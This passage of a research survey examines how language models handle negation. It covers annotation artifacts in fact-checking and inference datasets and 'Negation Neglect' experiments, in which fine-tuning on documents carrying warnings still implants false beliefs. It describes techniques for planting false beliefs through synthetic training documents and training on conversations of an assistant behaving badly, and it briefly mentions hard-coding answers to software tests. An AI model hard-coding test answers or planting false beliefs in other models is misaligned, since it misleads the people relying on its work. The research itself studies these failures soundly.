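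That result is less surprising given the order of the prompt. The question and proposed answer come before the instruction, and these models process text from left to right, so their activations before the instruction are identical in every version of the prompt. A readout at the last token of the proposed answer, before any request to judge it, already had an AUROC of 0.741, and later tokens can draw on the same information. The plain verdict would remain readable if a model formed a sound judgment and then misstated it, but also if it used that information badly when working out its answer to the negated question.

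Question difficulty could also have helped the readout, since a model is more often wrong on hard questions. Jang and colleagues tested one right and one wrong multiple-choice option per question as proposed answers. Both options come from the same question, so difficulty alone can't separate them. The isolated judgment still reached 0.827 when the question was negated, while the original readout fell from 0.885 to 0.518, so difficulty isn't the main explanation.

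Changing the activations would be a stronger test. When Jang and colleagues shifted them along the original readout's direction, verdicts moved towards "correct", while shifts in random directions had almost no effect. For yes-or-no answers, going from one standard deviation below to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points. But the original direction mixes judgment with expression, and they leave intervening on each separately to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the isolated judgment part affects the verdict.

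Expression failures also matter much less for plain questions, where the isolated judgment scored 0.818 and the verdict 0.788. Expressing the judgment better could therefore remove only a small part of the error. The large gaps between judgment and verdict come from negated questions and reversed labels.

The pattern extended to somewhat larger models. In Qwen2.5 32B, the original readout fell to 0.42 under the negated question, and the isolated judgment was within 0.007 of a readout fitted to that question. All the models were open, had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave one-word or one-sentence verdicts. A model that reasons in writing first might avoid the late confusion or make a different mistake in its reasoning.

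### Negating the question is different from negating the claim

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the word "incorrect" changes which word expresses a judgment but leaves the proposed answer the same. Adding "not" to "The Sun is a star", by contrast, changes the claim the model has to judge.

Negated claims and negated questions also seem to cause problems in different layers. With negated claims, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements gave reversed results in early layers and recovered in the middle layers. With negated questions, Jang and colleagues found agreement up to the middle layers and problems near the end. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that the network has to combine a claim's "not" with the facts before it can judge the claim, while a question's wording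 matters mainly when the network chooses its answer word.

A failure to express an internal judgment is therefore a poor explanation for the answers of Fukushima's groups of Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted false claims about the climate and also accepted the denials of those claims. The question was the same for both versions, and the letter that meant "true" varied at random. If the groups had been confused about what the answers meant, they would have made errors in both directions, but they consistently accepted whichever version they were given.

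Researchers could test both kinds of negation together. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varies them separately in a test of reasoning about what is probable. Some of its questions replace "correct" with "incorrect", some insert "not" into the question, and others negate the proposition itself. Researchers could apply the same design to the four claims about the Sun and many similar claims, and compare the isolated judgment with the verdict in each case. If a model judges the claims correctly but expresses its judgments badly, its isolated scores should be high for the two true claims and low for the two false ones, however the question is worded. If endorsement bias affects the judgment itself, the scores should be high for all four.

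## What training teaches about negated and denied claims

A language model that favours assertions, or that rejects sentences containing "not", must have learned to do so in training. Preference training can reward agreement, and pre-training can produce attention heads that promote a word whether or not the sentence negates it. Labelled examples can teach a model to associate "not" with the verdict "false", and documents that repeat a claim can teach the model that claim even if they include warnings that it is false.

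### When "did not" predicts the label

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia and labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. Annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, counted how often particular phrases occurred with each label. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", compared with 20% of all claims. The figure was 87–90% for "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to".

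A classifier could therefore do well without any evidence. BERT, trained on the claims alone, labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, a leading system that did use the evidence, reached only 69.7%. BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and may have stored some of the facts, but a simpler classifier that started from random word representations still reached 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing must have come from wording.

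Schuster and colleagues then built a balanced test. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated the contrary, and combined them in all four ways:

| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | refuted | supported |
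| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | supported | refuted |

In the balanced test, each claim appears once with each label, so its wording can't predict the answer. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original two-label data to 58.7% on this test, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of BERT with evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

The cue was hard to train away. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims in which a give-away phrase appeared with a label other than its usual one. This reduced the link between "did not" and "refuted" from 83% to 35%, but BERT's accuracy on the balanced test rose only to 61.6%. The best later method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66%.

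Datasets for natural language inference had the same flaw. In this task, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each type. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradiction said that she was not taking money for any of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. A simple classifier that used these and other clues, without seeing the premise, labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Adam Poliak and colleagues tested ten such datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*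 (2018), and in six of them a model that saw only the hypothesis did clearly better than always choosing the most common label.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily help. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes a clue for those. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the classes instead.

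These old classifiers learned a negation-cue effect directly from their labels. Similar data may have contributed to the same effect in Flan-T5-xxl and Vicuna-13B, but the dataset studies can't establish that. Labels also can't be the only source. *Represented but misread* reports that the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" to almost every negated statement about cities before any training as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers fixed this in both. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly, so pre-training doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

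### Documents that deny their own story

Most training text doesn't label claims as true or false, so a model has to learn which are true from the text itself. Researchers have studied this by training models on documents written about a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described a world in which the claim is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, and had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. After training on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as much ordinary web text, Llama 3.3 70B used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept its implanted beliefs when another model argued against them over four turns.

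Slocum and colleagues also noticed that a disclaimer at the start of each document did little to prevent this. Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues investigated the effect in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. Those about Sheeran include online discussions of whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The researchers then added several sentences before and after each text saying that the claim was false. One such warning, quoted in Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

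Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim. They then asked 50 questions per claim, of four kinds, including open-ended questions, questions with a gap to fill, and questions that checked whether the model would do more than repeat the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate (%) |
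|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3 |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so it isn't limited to one model family.

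The last row of the table rules out the simplest explanation, that the model can't understand the warnings. When it read the same documents in its prompt, it mostly rejected the claims. A model interprets a prompt with the knowledge it already has, while training changes that knowledge. Accordingly, in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models under pressure often abandoned false claims that a prompt had presented as true, but mostly kept those learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by training models to adopt facts listed in the prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but the models still abandoned them when a user kept pushing back.

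### Putting "not" inside the sentence

Two changes to the documents did reduce belief in the false claims. When the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, the average belief rate was 39.9%, with higher rates for the more plausible claims. When new documents denied the claim within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

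The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly but still wrote "dentist" in fill-in-the-gap questions. Mayne and colleagues suspected that thousands of denials had taught it to associate the name with the profession. They repeated the training but left words related to dentistry out of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and belief dropped to 1.6%. Models make a similar error when they complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog".

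The two sets of documents also differ in more than the position of the negation. The ones with separate warnings contain a detailed story in which Sheeran wins, whereas the new ones describe the story as a myth throughout. The improvement could come from putting "not" in the sentence, from removing the supporting detail, or from both. A fairer test would change only the sentences that state the claim, although the rest of the text might then make little sense.

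Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

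They then varied the number and the wording independently. Training passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led the models to report arrests in 58% of answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 67% when it was 183. Passages that described charges instead never led the models to report arrests, with either number. Correcting the number therefore did little to remove the false claim about arrests, while changing the wording worked well.

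### Why the model doesn't absorb a separate warning

The training objective makes the failure less mysterious. Let *w* be the warning and *d* the story that follows it. Leaving aside any text after the story, fine-tuning on the document minimises

loss = −log P(*w*) − log P(*d* given *w*)

Both terms reward predicting the document, and neither directly rewards a correct answer to "Who won the 100 metres in 2024?" when no warning precedes the question. A model can predict the story better by storing either the claim that Sheeran won or the pattern that documents with this kind of warning go on to say he won. Only the second keeps the claim separate from the model's other knowledge.

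Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn such a solution and keep it. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the model on documents with repeated warnings and on answers to 150 questions. The answers were sampled from the original model and didn't accept the claim. The loss on documents not used in training fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra answers. The model could evidently learn to predict the documents just as well while denying the claim.

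In the second phase, Mayne and colleagues removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents. The model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true, so training tends to produce this solution even though another fits the documents equally well. They call the explanation partial because the source of the bias is unexplained. The extra answers might also have taught the model only a shallow habit of denying the claim in chat. Further training could have weakened that habit even if models had no general bias towards representing claims as true.

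In a short experiment left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. The model did not come to believe the claim. This fits the explanation based on the loss, because the model could take the claim from the message, so storing it would have done little to improve its predictions.

Penman suggests that the warnings may fail because they make up a small share of each document's tokens. But the repeated reminders took up much more of the text and still failed, which is evidence against this explanation.

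### Objections to the experiment

Some readers objected that people behave similarly, since repetition makes a statement seem more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Mayne and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, warnings like theirs cancel the effect in people, though they are unsure whether this lasts. The effect is also much smaller in people. Few who read about this experiment will believe that Sheeran won an Olympic medal.

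Another objection is that a denial can be evidence for the claim it denies. If a newspaper insisted at length that a politician had not met a certain person in a certain shop last Tuesday, readers might start to suspect that he had. But this reasoning should apply at least as strongly to "Sheeran did not win", and models learned that sentence correctly.

Models don't believe that Harry Potter is real, but this doesn't show that they heed such labels, because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, many other documents discuss him as fiction. They also recall an unpublished run in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief in the more outlandish claims was near zero. Ordinary training data, in which many sources contradict a false story, may therefore protect models from much of the effect.

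Retracted scientific papers could be a natural test because they often carry a notice much like the warnings. In rough early trials, models repeated findings from some retracted papers but identified the studies as retracted when asked about them. But the original papers had usually circulated without the notice, so the models may have learned the findings from those copies.

The objection that is hardest to dismiss concerns the training method. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The results were stable as they varied the number of added weights, but only up to a limit, and they didn't train all the model's weights. They agree that lower learning rates, or spreading the documents through pre-training, could give different results. The experiment is strong evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim, but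 much weaker evidence about what models learn from occasional denials on the web.

### Fiction labels and forbidden behaviour

The effect extends to other labels. Mayne and colleagues tested four, including some that called the claims fictional and some that gave them a 3% probability of being true. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, average belief rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every label, although a model that applied the 3% figure would have hardly changed its answers.

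They also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, each introduced by a warning not to respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B adopted the behaviour about as often as when it was trained without the warning, especially on questions close to the training examples, but some other models did not.

This result seems to conflict with *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which describes making a model less likely to learn a bad behaviour by requesting that behaviour in the training prompts, for example by telling the model to hard-code the answers to a software test. The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* treats both findings as cases in which a model only partly learns to tie a behaviour to its context, and asks why the context works fairly well in one case and badly in the other. A possible answer from the discussion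 of *Negation Neglect* is that context limits how far a behaviour spreads to new situations but doesn't stop the model from learning it. That would explain why the warnings failed most clearly on familiar questions, but nobody in the discussion had tested this idea.

### Teaching a model to use the label

Models can learn to discount an unreliable source under some conditions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, and on questions about those names. Each definition carried one of two random strings. One string always came with definitions that matched the answers, and the other with definitions that didn't. When the model was later given new definitions, it made more use of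 those with the reliable string. The difference was small, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

Here, distinguishing the strings was useful in the first stage of training, because the reliable definitions helped the model predict the answers. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* had no such benefit. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents of this kind to learn what the warnings imply. Their small attempt to teach this had mixed or negative results.

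Penman reproduced Negation Neglect in the much smaller Qwen3-8B, using two of the original claims, and tried two remedies. The first, in-context distillation, uses a copy of the model with a prompt stating that the documents are fictional. The model being trained learns to match this copy's answers as it learns the documents. The second, Goggles, is a small network that alters the weight updates during training. Penman first trained it on other documents so that the altered updates would lead to answers like a prompted copy's, then applied it to the new documents without one.

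| Training | Sheeran claim treated as false (%) | Dentist claim treated as false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 |
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 |
| Documents without warnings, with in-context distillation | 95 | 100 |
| Documents without warnings, with Goggles | 94 | 76 |

Both remedies add a signal about how the model should answer questions later, which the ordinary loss lacks. Distillation did at least as well as Goggles on these claims, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Goggles doesn't need these, though it took about 190 hours of processor time to train and stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one used in its own training. Penman tested Goggles only with LoRA on this one model.

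Correcting a model's false belief can leave other damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals and later on the true ones. In one experiment, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They then asked it whether a country's capital was among four listed cities. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others, a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.03. Decisions based on these answers were right 10.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a model that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, but a test that only asked for the capital would have missed it in either case.

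### A false belief can be consistent

A model that has acquired a false belief in this way could still handle "not" correctly. It might call "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres" true and "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres" false. Both answers would be wrong but consistent with each other, like those of the imagined model that classifies the Sun as a planet.

Implanted beliefs aren't always this stable. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Beliefs that contradict basic science were generally the most fragile. Since a model's answer can depend on the task, researchers should test an implanted belief in more than one way.

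A false belief alone doesn't explain endorsement bias like that of Fukushima's Llama groups, which accepted both claims and their denials. Negation Neglect and endorsement bias might still be related if both came from a general tendency to treat whatever a text asserts as true. The experiments don't test for this tendency, because they measure a model's belief in particular claims that appeared in thousands of its training documents, not its verdicts on unfamiliar claims and their denials.
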